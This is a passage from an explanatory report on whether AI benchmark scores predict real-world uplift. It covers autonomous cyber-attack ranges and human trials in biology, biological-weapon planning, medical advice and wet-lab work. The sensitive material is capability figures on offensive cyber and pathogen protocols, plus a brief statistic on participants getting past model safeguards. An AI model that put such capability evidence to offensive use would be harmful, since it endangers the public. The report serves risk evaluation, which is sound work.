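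Retries use computing time, so results depend on how much a model is allowed. AISI allowed up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) per attempt on the range. It found that models kept getting further as they used more tokens, and it expects that Mythos Preview would have gone further with a larger allowance. An attacker can also repeat the whole operation. At a rate of three completions in ten attempts, five independent attempts would have an 83 per cent chance of producing at least one success.

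The table is too optimistic when repeated tries fail for the same reason. An agent that lacks a fact it needs may fail a step on the tenth try as it did on the first, which stops the whole attack. Errors can also go unnoticed. If an agent records the wrong password at step 5, the problem may not appear until step 20, and the agent may then look for the cause in the wrong place. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, which introduces tests built around whole scenarios, describes models that do well on single tasks but struggle to put them in order and recover from their own mistakes.

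### Where agents get stuck

If agents stall because they lack knowledge, an exam could in principle predict the stalls, provided it had questions on the particular step. Even then, the missing knowledge would hardly change an average score over thousands of questions. If agents stall because they lose track of what they have done, no knowledge question would predict it.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and compared their scores on 70 short tasks with their progress on the cyber ranges. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on the short tasks but got only as far as the older Opus 4.5 on the range "The Last Ones". It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Sonnet 4.5 on that range. AISI says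 it can't tell from these results whether a model stalled because it lacked the security skill for that step or because it couldn't sustain a long plan.

An evaluator could test whether a lack of knowledge stopped an agent by giving it the missing information and seeing whether it then finishes the task. Cybench already allows something similar, because evaluators can run it with or without guidance on the intermediate steps.

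The open-weight results also mean that short practical tasks are imperfect predictors of performance on long ones, even though both involve real commands on working systems. Short tasks are probably still better predictors than knowledge tests. Among the three *CAIBench* models with all the scores, alias0 had the highest knowledge average but the lowest Cybench score, and it also came last on the ranges. AISI gives its range comparison less weight because it has only a few ranges and many more short tasks.

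Scores on short tasks are also nearing their maximum. Mythos Preview succeeded on every attempt at AISI's six longest short tasks, which AISI estimates would take an expert eight hours or more, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. However, a newer version of the model failed four of ten attempts on "The Last Ones".

### Practice networks and defended ones

Completing a range is a proxy for carrying out a real attack. The *Beam Model Technical Report* calls strong capture-the-flag results necessary but not sufficient evidence of real-world offensive ability, partly because the practice systems are isolated and the agent doesn't have to maintain its access or operate against hardened targets. AISI's ranges are more realistic, but they have no active defenders, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alarm.

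The lack of defenders in AISI's current ranges matters most when an agent retries failed steps. Suppose an agent succeeds on 90 per cent of tries at each of the 32 steps and can retry as often as it likes. Without defenders, it always finishes eventually. If each failed try has a one-in-five chance of alerting someone who ends the attack, it finishes only about 49 per cent of the time. Defenders would stop an agent less often if it made fewer errors, so first-try accuracy, which exams come closer to measuring, should matter more in a defended network than in the current ranges. AISI is building ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, which could test this.

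In attacks on less protected systems, a model's ability to act alone may already matter more than its usefulness as an adviser. RAND, a US research institute, had earlier given people AI tools for offensive security tasks and found no statistically significant improvement in their performance. Participants almost never solved the harder problems. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) then compared agents with people and concluded that by April 2026 agents had made offensive capabilities much more widely available than the models of 2025 had, even to users without special expertise. The models had improved between the two studies, so removing the person from the task can't explain the whole change. But a novice who hands the work to an agent no longer has to understand its answers or carry them out.

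## Does a high-scoring model help untrained people answer questions and write plans?

Untrained people answer hard biology questions much better with AI models than with the internet alone, but usually worse than the models alone. In a large trial on medical advice, however, people gained nothing from using models that could identify almost every condition on their own.

Uplift, the improvement over what people achieve with other resources, depends on the user as well as the model. Suppose a model answers a share *m* of the questions correctly by itself. With its help, a user gets a share *a* of those questions right, and a share *c* of the questions the model gets wrong. If the user would have got a share *b* of all the questions right with the internet alone, the uplift is

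*ma* + (1 − *m*)*c* − *b*.

An exam measures only *m*. Its score overstates what a user gets if *a* is well below 1. For example, a first-time baker may tell the model that the bread is "bad" without mentioning that it is dense and pale, or may not believe a correct explanation. The score can also understate what a user gets, because the baker can raise *c* by asking follow-up questions, trying a second model and checking doubtful claims. If *b* is already high, even a perfect model adds little.

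### Novices with models on biology questions

In February 2026, Zhang and colleagues compared novices with and without models on eight sets of tasks. Six were question sets: the virology test (VCT), the Human Pathogen and Molecular Biology tests, World Class Bio, LAB-Bench, and Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from many fields. The other two required work on a computer. ABC-Bench is SecureBio's set of laboratory tasks done in code, and Long-Form Virology is a six-part design exercise.

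Ten people, mostly from fields such as English, film and psychology, answered the questions over two months. They alternated between working with and without models, so the comparison does not depend much on differences in their ability. Another 47 people, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program in Python, did the computer tasks. Each worked either with models or without them, usually on one task. Time limits ranged from an hour and a half for a VCT question to 13 hours for Long-Form Virology. Everyone could search the web, and those working with models could use several, including o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

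Accuracy was about 5 per cent without models and over 17 per cent with them, or about 3.4 times as high. Zhang and colleagues describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is a ratio of odds. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so multiplying the odds by 4.16 raises a 5 per cent chance to about 18 per cent. If accuracy without models was exactly 5 per cent, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the odds ratio, 2.63 to 6.87, would put accuracy with models between about 12 and 27 per cent.

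On the Human Pathogen test, novices scored 10.4 per cent without models and 41.3 per cent with them. On VCT they scored 5.1 per cent without models and 27.7 per cent with them, higher than the expert virologists' average. The largest gain was on ABC-Bench's Fragment Design task, from 16.7 to 77.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues also counted how many changes would turn each virology and molecular biology answer into the correct one. Answers from the group with models needed fewer changes at every checkpoint, so all-or-nothing marking doesn't explain the gains on those questions.

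These differences are too large to result from a lucky choice of questions. The Human Pathogen result covers 40 questions, and if one person answered each question in each condition, the scores correspond to about four correct answers without models and about 17 with them. A bigger weakness is that only ten participants produced all the answers to the question sets, and another ten might have gained much more or much less. Some participants had also tested language models or written prompts before, which probably made them better at using models than most beginners. Those who answered the questions earned an hourly wage with no bonus for correct answers, so they had little reason to cheat when they had no model or to persist with a question that seemed hopeless.

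### An exception, and some questions found online

Long-Form Virology was the only task set on which models didn't help. Participants scored 58.2 per cent without models and 53.4 per cent with them. There were only about 15 participants, so this gap could easily be due to chance and is no reason to think models made people worse.

Zhang and colleagues suspect that models made no difference because every participant already had the key research paper and only had to interpret it, not find it. In the formula above, the paper raised *b*, leaving less for a model to add. If this is right, part of the gain on the other tasks came from models finding and simplifying literature, and a novice who already had the right paper would gain less from a model. The study had no comparison group without the paper, so it didn't test this explanation.

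Both groups scored zero on ABC-Bench's Screening Evasion task, so there was no uplift there either. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4, a model from about the same time, averaged 39 per cent on that task when it worked as an agent. The comparison is loose because the participants used a different selection of models, but it suggests that people can get no useful result on a task that a model can partly do alone.

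A few participants found questions from Humanity's Last Exam and LAB-Bench online in full. Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers for Humanity's Last Exam early. They continued with LAB-Bench because participants could find few of its questions, and they asked participants not to look at the answers. Removing both sets would not change the large gains on VCT, the Human Pathogen test and Fragment Design.

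The small number of questions matters more for the claim that people using a model can outperform it. The clearest case was Humanity's Last Exam, where novices with models scored 27.8 per cent and the best model alone scored 21.1 per cent. But the study used only 18 of the exam's questions, so 27.8 per cent is five correct answers. The 95 per cent confidence interval for that score runs from about 12 to 51 per cent, which includes the model's score.

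### Why people did worse than the models

On most of the question sets, the best model alone outscored the novices who were using models.

| Question set | Novices with models | Models alone | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 27.7% | 43.8% (o3) | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 41.3% | 41.1% (average) | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | 25.3% | 49.2% (best) | 32.5% |
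| LAB-Bench | 42.2% | 60.5% (best) | – |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 27.8% | 21.1% (best) | – |

The o3 score comes from the original testing of VCT, while the novices answered 60 of its questions. If the novices did no better than the internet group on the questions o3 couldn't answer, they must have correctly answered about 57 per cent of the questions it could, so nearly half of what the model knew would not have made it into their answers.

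One reason is that participants didn't always trust good answers. Zhang and colleagues used a language model to label what participants wrote about their work. By this measure, 83 per cent of participants with models tried to check an answer, and 52 per cent were unsure which model to believe. One participant wrote that two models contradicted each other on a VCT question, so they had to search elsewhere. Participants who deferred more to the models tended to score higher. Novices who can't judge an answer will sometimes replace a correct one with a wrong one, so checking can lower their score when the model is more accurate than they are.

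Participants also made limited use of the strongest tools. They used Gemini's Deep Research, which searches the web and writes a report, on 37.5 per cent of tasks. Only 11 per cent used Claude Opus 4, which came out halfway through the study.

The labels are rough. The study had only 57 participants, but all the published percentages for the group with models are multiples of 1/77, so they probably count some people more than once. The finding that 89.6 per cent showed no difficulty in getting past the models' safeguards also needs caution, because it counts people who didn't mention any difficulty, and some of them may have had trouble without writing about it.

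Participants with models were also overconfident. When they reported complete confidence, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time, compared with about 35 per cent for participants without models.

The participants who could use models all had a similar selection, so the study can't show whether a model with a higher exam score gives more uplift. An evaluator would have to assign different models to different groups to find that out.

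### Plans for acquiring a biological weapon

Anthropic has run trials in which people write a whole plan instead of answering separate questions. According to its *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. A control group had basic internet resources, and the others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans on the main steps of the process. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) reports that each group had eight to ten participants, that Anthropic found them through two contractors, and that the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans.

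People given Claude 4 models, especially Claude Opus 4, scored much higher than the control group, and their plans had substantially fewer critical failures. Critical failures are the more useful safety measure, because a plan can earn most of the marks and still contain one mistake that would stop it from working.

Trials this small can detect only a large effect. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between two groups of nine would have a standard error of about nine points. Anthropic also calls these trials imperfect proxies, partly because they don't test hands-on skill.

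Ho and Berg object that outsiders can't tell what the scores mean, because Anthropic hasn't published the grading rubric or explained its thresholds. Anthropic defined a significant additional risk partly as a fivefold increase over the internet group's score of 25 per cent. That would require a score of 125 per cent, which no model could reach if scores can't exceed 100 per cent. Ho and Berg acknowledge that the scale might go higher, but Anthropic didn't give its range.

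They accept that publishing the full rubric might help an attacker. But publishing the range of possible scores would pose little danger, and readers need it to interpret the result.

The trial also provides little evidence on whether exam scores predict uplift, because it has included few models. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's o4-mini about as capable as Claude Opus 4, but they point out that nobody knows how well it would do in Anthropic's trial. The Future of Life Institute listed no such trial for the six other developers it assessed, while Ho and Berg mention an earlier text-based one for Meta's Llama 3.

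Anthropic contrasts its result with a similar experiment from 2023, in which attack plans written with language models were not significantly different from plans written with the internet alone. Better models are a plausible reason for the change, but the experiments also had different participants and graders, and neither compared an old model with a new one.

### Newer models in newer trials

Later trials allow a rough comparison between models. *Section 2: RSP Evaluations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's safety report on Claude Mythos Preview, reports a virology trial in which participants wrote protocols. Participants averaged 4.3 critical failures with Mythos Preview, 6.6 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 5.6 with Claude Opus 4.5, and none produced a complete protocol.

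Mythos Preview, the most helpful of the three models, also had the highest VCT score, at 57.4 per cent. Opus 4.6 scored 48.3 per cent, and TakeOverBench lists Opus 4.5 at about 48 per cent. Those two scores gave no reason to expect that people would make one more critical failure with Opus 4.6 than with Opus 4.5, though chance may explain that difference. Three models, two of them with nearly the same score, are too few to establish a relationship, but the same comparison across more models could.

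The participants in this trial were biologists, so it doesn't directly show whether a model helps untrained people. Anthropic has also shifted its attention toward experts. *Review of the CB risk determination*, an outside assessment from September 2026 of the company's chemical and biological tests on Claude Mythos 5.1, reports that the tests focus on whether a model can replace expert researchers or meaningfully speed up their work. Most of the evidence came from trials with people, which suggests that Anthropic still doesn't rely on automated tests alone for its risk determination.

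### Protocols that might work

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) describes a study in which people without scientific training wrote protocols for recreating a virus. Those using leading models had 4.7 times the odds of those with only the internet of writing a feasible protocol (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9), so the advantage is unlikely to be due to chance.

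Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* said this made success "almost five times more likely". That is correct only if very few people succeed without a model. An odds ratio of 4.7 can mean quite different changes in the success rate, as these invented starting rates show.

| Feasible with the internet alone | Feasible with models | Increase in the success rate |
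|---|---|---|
| 5% | 20% | 4.0 times |
| 20% | 54% | 2.7 times |
| 50% | 82% | 1.6 times |

The first row would mean that most novices still fail, while the last would mean that half of them never needed a model.

A protocol can also count as feasible but have flaws that keep it from working. AISI scores protocols written by models on a ten-point scale, on which anything below five lacks at least one essential component. It then tested selected protocols in a laboratory to check that the scores were meaningful. Anthropic instead counts the critical failures in each protocol. This difference in standards may explain why AISI found that novices produced feasible protocols, while Anthropic's biologists produced no complete ones.

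AISI's other results suggest that question scores can at least give early warning. Models first outscored biologists with doctorates on AISI's open-ended biology questions in early 2024, and first wrote feasible protocols by themselves late that year. But general progress could explain this sequence, and these results cover only what models write alone. AISI's odds ratio doesn't show whether novices with the highest-scoring models wrote the best protocols.

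### Patients and chatbots

Researchers can study the same problem openly, and with many more people, by testing medical advice. The University of Oxford's *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (2026) describes a trial in which doctors wrote detailed scenarios, such as one about a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out. Participants had to name the likely condition and decide what to do next, such as see a family doctor or go to hospital.

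Reuters' *Oxford study shows AI no better than other methods* (2026) reports that the trial had ten scenarios and 1,298 participants in Britain. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and the rest used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine or the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

| | Models alone | People using models |
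|---|---|---|
| Identified a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right next step | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with models did no better than people without them on either measure. With this many participants, the drop from 95 to under 35 per cent is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The models' own results also wrongly predicted which part of the task people would find easier. The models alone were much better at naming the condition than at choosing the next step, but people using them were better at choosing the next step, probably because someone can decide to go to hospital without knowing what is wrong.

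The researchers read 30 of the conversations closely to see what went wrong. Participants often left out important details or got them wrong, and the models sometimes gave misleading answers. Small changes in wording could change the advice completely. Reuters describes two people with the symptoms of bleeding on the brain. One described the "worst headache ever", and the model correctly told that person to go to hospital. The other described a "terrible" headache, and the model recommended lying down in a dark room. Even when a model mentioned the right condition, it often mixed good and bad suggestions, and users struggled to tell them apart.

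University of Oxford researchers also compared users' results with standard tests that involve no real users, and found that models that did well on those tests faltered with people. According to Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots*, they concluded that neither existing benchmarks nor simulated conversations predict the problems that arise with real users. Three models are too few to tell whether the one with the best exam score was the most helpful, and all three are now old. A newer model might ask about a stiff neck before giving advice, which would recover some of the lost information, but a medical exam wouldn't measure that habit because its questions already contain the relevant facts.

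### When a person gains from the model

The medical models knew more of the answers than the biology models did, yet only the biology novices gained. The formula for uplift helps to explain this. If users do as well on questions the model gets wrong as they would have done with the internet, *c* equals *b*, and the uplift simplifies to

*m*(*a* − *b*).

On VCT, *m* was about 0.44, *a* about 0.57 and *b* about 0.05, which gives an uplift of about 23 percentage points. In the medical trial, *m* was about 0.95 for naming the condition, but people with models were no more likely to be right than people without them. So *a* was about equal to *b*, and the uplift is about zero whatever the value of *m*.

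Two differences between the studies explain much of this. The internet gave novices almost no help on VCT questions, while the public can find reasonable medical advice without AI. The biology participants could also give the model a complete question written by a specialist, along with the possible answers, whereas the patients had to work out for themselves which details to mention.

Under the same assumption, a low score limits uplift. A model that answers 5 per cent of the questions correctly can raise users' scores by at most five percentage points, even if they adopt every correct answer. Uplift can exceed this limit if a long conversation brings out knowledge that a single question didn't, or if users combine several models.

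A novice whose experiment has failed has to notice what matters and describe it to the model, as the patients did. But even a partly understood answer may help, because the novice, like the biology participants, has few good alternatives to the model.

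## Do high scores predict what untrained people achieve in a laboratory?

In the largest laboratory trial so far, novices with some of the highest-scoring models of mid-2025 completed a sequence of tasks no more often than novices with the internet alone. The trial rules out the large gain that most forecasters expected, but it was too small to rule out a moderate one. It also covered only one generation of models, so it can't show whether people achieve more as exam scores rise.

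### Eight weeks in the laboratory

Hong and colleagues, most of them at the research non-profit Active Site, ran the trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half had a background in biological subjects.

Everyone first received four hours of training in using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 76 people to work with the internet alone and 77 to work with the internet and AI models. Because the assignment was random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be due to chance can be attributed to the models. The trial had 39 four-hour sessions, and participants attended 37 on average.

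Hong and colleagues chose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for their scores on the virology test (VCT), ProtocolQA and a set of questions about DNA cloning. The models included o3, which had outscored most virologists, and ran with the developers' safety filters off. The trial therefore tested whether models that answer questions this well would make a beginner much more capable, as evaluators might infer from the scores.

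The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Together they represent the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence, though the trial used a harmless virus. Participants received a goal for each task but no instructions, and had to work out which materials they needed. They could try as often as they liked.

Two couriers collected the samples and mixed those from both groups, so the scientists who assessed them didn't know who had used a model. Before the trial, Hong and colleagues registered their main measure, whether a person completed all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

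### Who finished

Four of the 77 people who could use AI models completed the core tasks, as did five of the 76 who had only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates for the individual tasks, and Hong and colleagues give the P values.

| Task | Internet alone | Internet and models | P value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.759 |
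| Micropipetting | 78% | 82% | 0.329 |
| Cell culture (core) | 55% | 69% | 0.059 |
| Molecular cloning (core) | 18% | 16% | 0.752 |
| Virus production (core) | 12% | 18% | 0.192 |
| RNA quantification | 7% | 10% | 0.290 |

A P value here is the probability of getting a result at least this favourable to the models if they made no difference. For the core tasks it is 0.759, so chance alone would produce such a result about three times in four. Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if its P value is below 0.05, and none of these results meets that threshold.

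Cell culture came closest to showing a benefit from models, with 68.8 per cent of participants succeeding with them and 55.3 per cent without. If models made no difference to cell culture, a gap this large in their favour would appear about 6 per cent of the time. But Hong and colleagues also tested three other tasks as secondary measures, and with four independent tests, the chance of at least one P value this low would be about 22 per cent even if models made no difference to any of the tasks.

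Other results make it more likely that models help with cell culture. Participants with models succeeded about six days sooner on average, and those who succeeded typically needed three attempts instead of four. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions, 79.7 per cent succeeded with models and 62.5 per cent without, a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025). People who dropped out may differ from those who stayed, so this comparison is less reliable than the one that includes everyone.

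The result for the core tasks depends on very few people. If two more participants with models had finished, that group would have been ahead. The few who finished also seem to have been unusually capable. If success at each task had been independent of success at the others, about one person in the internet group would have completed all three, but five did. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, which explains part of the gap, but that alone would raise the expected number to only about two.

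Counting the people who finished everything therefore mainly measures what the strongest few could do, and could miss a benefit to the many others who went from failing at cell culture to succeeding.

### Signs of a modest benefit

Hong and colleagues analyzed all five tasks together, allowing for differences in task difficulty and individual skill. They estimate that access to models multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42. If 20 of 100 novices completed such a task with the internet alone, about 28 would do so with models.

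The 95 per cent credible interval for this ratio runs from 0.74 to 2.62, so the true ratio has a 95 per cent probability of being in that range if the assumptions behind the calculation are right. In the example, between 15 and 52 people might succeed with models. Hong and colleagues estimate a probability of about 86 per cent that models help at all.

The researchers chose this analysis after the trial, so it carries less weight than the measure they had registered. It also gives a ratio of 1.32 for the core tasks, although the observed completion rate with models was 0.79 times the rate without them. The two figures point in opposite directions because the calculation also counts gains on individual tasks, while the observed rate counts only the nine people who completed all three. The higher figure is reasonable if help with one task makes people more likely to finish all three, but nine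 finishers are too few to check that.

The models also seem to have helped people get further before failing. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after micropipetting into 22 steps. For every step except the last one in molecular cloning, a larger share of the model group got that far. The researchers estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability, depending on the task, that models raised the odds of reaching a later step.

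The lead on 21 of 22 steps is weaker evidence than it seems. Anyone who reaches the fifth step of a task has usually passed the first four, so an early lead can reappear at every later step. Some of the steps are also small, such as starting the task or requesting materials. The step results support a modest benefit, but they don't show that people who got further would have finished with more time.

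### What the null result rules out

A trial's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90 per cent power, assuming that 18.8 per cent of people would complete the core tasks with the internet and 40.4 per cent with models. Far fewer people finished in both groups, so the trial provided much less information than planned.

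The odds of finishing were 5 to 71 in the internet group, a completion rate of 6.6 per cent. Using that rate, they calculated that if models doubled the odds, raising the completion rate to about 12.3 per cent, the trial would have only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. It would have a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling of the odds, which would raise the completion rate to about 17.4 per cent.

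Detecting a doubling with 80 per cent power would take roughly 320 people in each group, more than four times as many as took part. *BioTIER* (2026), which presents a test of whether models refuse dangerous biological requests, also says that the high failure rate in both groups limited the trial's power.

The trial gives stronger evidence against a large gain in percentage points than against a large proportional gain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference between the groups runs from 9.9 points worse with models to 6.9 points better. The 22-point increase that the planners had assumed is well outside that range. As a ratio, the result is much less informative, because models might have cut the completion rate to a quarter or multiplied it by 2.6. The planners had expected the rate to slightly more than double, and the trial doesn't rule out a proportional increase of that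 size from the much lower starting rate.

The result means that novices with mid-2025 models were unlikely to complete these tasks in eight weeks, but the models may still have helped them. Even doubling a low success rate could matter for a safety decision if many people tried.

These limits apply to the trial's conditions. The organisers made the work easier than a real project by supplying a working laboratory, simplifying the cloning task and letting people complete the tasks separately, without using the product of one in the next. But participants could not study or consult a model outside the sessions, as a determined person would. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

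### What forecasters expected

The result surprised many specialists. Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) how many novices would complete the core tasks. Parry, Williams and colleagues report the survey in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

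| Median forecast | Internet alone | Internet and models |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The biosecurity experts' median forecasts fell between those of the other two groups. Overall, the forecasters expected models to raise the completion rate by about 15 percentage points, an increase outside the trial's confidence interval.

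One of the trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), says the trial suggests a lower risk than most experts had inferred from the benchmark results. Even when an exam score measures knowledge accurately, it can therefore lead people to make poor safety decisions if they overestimate the practical success that will follow.

But the forecasts depended on how hard the forecasters thought the work was, as well as on how much they thought models would help. The virologists greatly overestimated how many novices would succeed without a model, an error unrelated to exam scores. They expected models to multiply the completion rate by only about 1.3, close to the 1.32 that Hong and colleagues later estimated for the core tasks. The superforecasters were much closer on the completion rates with and without models, yet they expected models to double the rate. These ratios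 compare group medians, so they may differ from the gain that a typical member of each group expected.

The superforecasters' overall advantage is also uncertain. When Parry and colleagues repeatedly resampled the forecasts, the order of the three groups stayed the same in just over 75 per cent of the samples, so the groups could plausibly have ranked differently with another set of forecasters.

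Parry and colleagues had asked the forecasters for the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028, by accident or on purpose, with at least 100,000 deaths or a trillion dollars in damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again, knowing the trial's result. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. Their median estimate was 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found that 25 per cent of novices succeeded with models and 5 per cent without. They evidently thought laboratory results were relevant to the risk, but that a fivefold increase in novices' success would only about double it.

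The forecasters now expect modest progress. For a repeat of the trial, their median forecast of the completion rate with models is 7 per cent in 2026 and 11 per cent in 2030. They largely agree about 2026, with half of the forecasts between 6 and 7.5 per cent. But even the completion rate with mid-2025 models is uncertain, because four of 77 people finished, which gives a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 13 per cent.

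### A smaller trial with an older model

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, with ten employees who had never worked in a wet lab. Five used the internet, and the other five used both the internet and OpenAI's model o1. Each had up to two attempts at a three-day procedure for making bacteria produce a precursor of insulin. A specialist helped people who got stuck, so the pilot did not measure what they could do alone.

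| People who succeeded, out of five | Internet alone | Internet and o1 |
|---|---|---|
| All three days completed on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| All three days completed within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Laboratory analysis confirmed the product | 2 | 3 |

People with o1 did better on the first attempt, but a lead at least this large would appear about one time in four if the model made no difference. By the last measure, the groups differed by one person. In each group, one person completed every day's work but had no detectable product. An evaluator who only watched people follow the steps would have counted those two as successes.

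During design work before the pilot, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that could see and speak. It repeatedly told them to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. The problem seemed to disappear when the team switched to o1, although participants complained that reading o1's long answers slowed the work. A written exam could easily miss an error like the red button, because exam questions don't usually depend on the equipment in front of the user.

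In the pilot, three of the five people without a model finished within two attempts, which left little room for a model to help. In the Active Site trial, by contrast, so few people finished that a moderate benefit was hard to detect. The Los Alamos team recommends a procedure that almost nobody can complete without a model, divided into segments that people can attempt even if they fail an earlier one. Such a procedure would clearly reveal a large effect. But if models help only a little, hardly anyone in either group will finish, and researchers will need the segment results to detect the difference.

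Comparing the two trials provides almost no evidence about whether VCT scores predict laboratory results, because the trials differed in more than the model used. OpenAI's o1, the older model, seems to have given more help than o3 despite scoring lower on VCT. But the Los Alamos procedure took three days, while the Active Site tasks took weeks, and the participants and the support they received also differed.

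### No results yet for 2026 models

No laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026 appears to have been published. In a September review, Chan and colleagues still rely on the Active Site trial for their main evidence on physical work. They contrast its results with the larger gains that novices using models made on written and computer-based tasks.

Reflection, the developer of the Beam model, ran a small trial with people in 2026. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report*, novices used either Beam or another recent model, Kimi K3, to plan how to reconstruct a virus. Assessors checked the plans for 14 elements that a protocol would need to work in a laboratory. Plans written with Beam scored lower than those written with Kimi K3, but the participants had no laboratory and nobody tested their plans. Reflection says it is in the early stages of wet lab trials for more capable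 models.

The lack of newer trials matters because VCT scores have risen since the Active Site trial, and agents now do computer-based laboratory design work that the 2025 participants had to do with a chatbot. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models in the Active Site trial often gave incorrect advice, which newer models might do less often. The 2025 result is therefore a poor guide to current models, though none of this shows that novices would now succeed more often in a laboratory.

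### Why one trial can't validate an exam

Even a much larger version of the Active Site trial could not have measured how well exam scores predict laboratory success. The ordinary correlation between a score *x* and an outcome *y* is

*r* = cov(*x*, *y*) / (*s*<sub>x</sub>*s*<sub>y</sub>),

where cov(*x*, *y*) measures how much the two vary together and *s*<sub>x</sub> and *s*<sub>y</sub> measure how much each varies by itself. If every participant has the same set of models, the exam score doesn't vary. Then *s*<sub>x</sub> is zero and the correlation has no value. A thousand more participants would give a more precise success rate for that set of models but would still leave the correlation undefined.

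The models in the trial had different exam scores, but that doesn't solve the problem, because participants chose which models to use and could switch between them or use several at once. If users of o3 had done better than users of another model, the reason might have been that more capable people preferred o3. The selection of models also changed during the trial. GPT-5 became available on 7 August and Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end.

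The trial can only test a prediction about that group of models. It is evidence against the claim that a model will help people much in the laboratory if it outscores most experts. It did not test whether higher-scoring models help more, which could still be true if people need a model better than those of mid-2025 before they benefit much.

### A trial that could

To test that claim, evaluators would need to randomly assign people to models with different exam scores, such as 25, 40 and 55 per cent on VCT, and give one group only the internet. Everyone would attempt the same tasks in the same laboratory. If success rose with the scores, the exam would have some predictive value, and evaluators could estimate how much a ten-point gain matters.

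METR proposes running trials about twice a year, with several models in each, and using the results to check the exams that developers run on every release. The author counts four frontier models released during the eight weeks of the Active Site trial, so a separate trial for each release would be impractical. The proposal assumes that developers can tighten a model's safeguards if a later trial finds a problem. Developers can't do this for open-weight models, because they can't recall the weights after release.

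Cost may be less of an obstacle to laboratory trials than it seems. The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with METR's estimate of $0.4 million for VCT and its figure of $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. *BioTIER*, however, concludes that such studies are too slow, expensive and ethically constrained to replace tests of the model alone. METR accepts that exams can be rerun on new models, but argues that they lose much of their value when models outscore the experts within months. It says skilled staff are the scarcest resource. The Active Site trial took four people more than a year.

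Adding a model to a running trial is straightforward, according to METR, but comparing models takes many participants. If 60 per cent of novices succeeded at cell culture with one model and 70 per cent with another, each group would need about 280 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. A trial the size of Active Site's would be adequate only for large effects. It would have about an 85 per cent chance of detecting a 15-point rise in completion of the core tasks, METR's example of a result that would matter for policy.

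If novices in repeated trials succeed more often in 2027 than in 2025, the models may have improved, or people may have become more used to working with them. Including the same older model in every round would help separate these explanations, because any change in its users' results could not come from the model. Evaluators could also include both GPT-5.5 and the biology-trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5 to see whether biology scores add any information about how well novices do.

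Even so, the number of models will remain small. With three new models per round and two rounds a year, reaching the 40 needed for a reasonably precise correlation would take about seven years. More realistically, evaluators could publish a forecast based on the exam scores before each round, then compare it with the result. After four or five rounds, they would know whether such forecasts are usually close or, as in 2025, much too high.

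The Los Alamos team doubts that formal hypothesis tests suit such trials, because people differ too much and success is hard to measure. It would use large trials to find where models help or mislead people, then build an exam from those moments with text, images and sound. Every new model could take that exam without a laboratory. Questions based on what beginners struggle with might well predict their laboratory results better than questions written by specialists, but evaluators would need a later trial with other models to check.

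## Why did good answers not turn into laboratory success?

Wrong advice explains a large share of the failures in the Active Site trial, where novices with high-scoring AI models did no better in the laboratory than novices with the internet alone. In one task, many of the novices with models started lab work with components that could not have worked. The other two leading explanations are that text can't convey hands-on skill and that novices didn't know how to question a model or recognise a bad answer.

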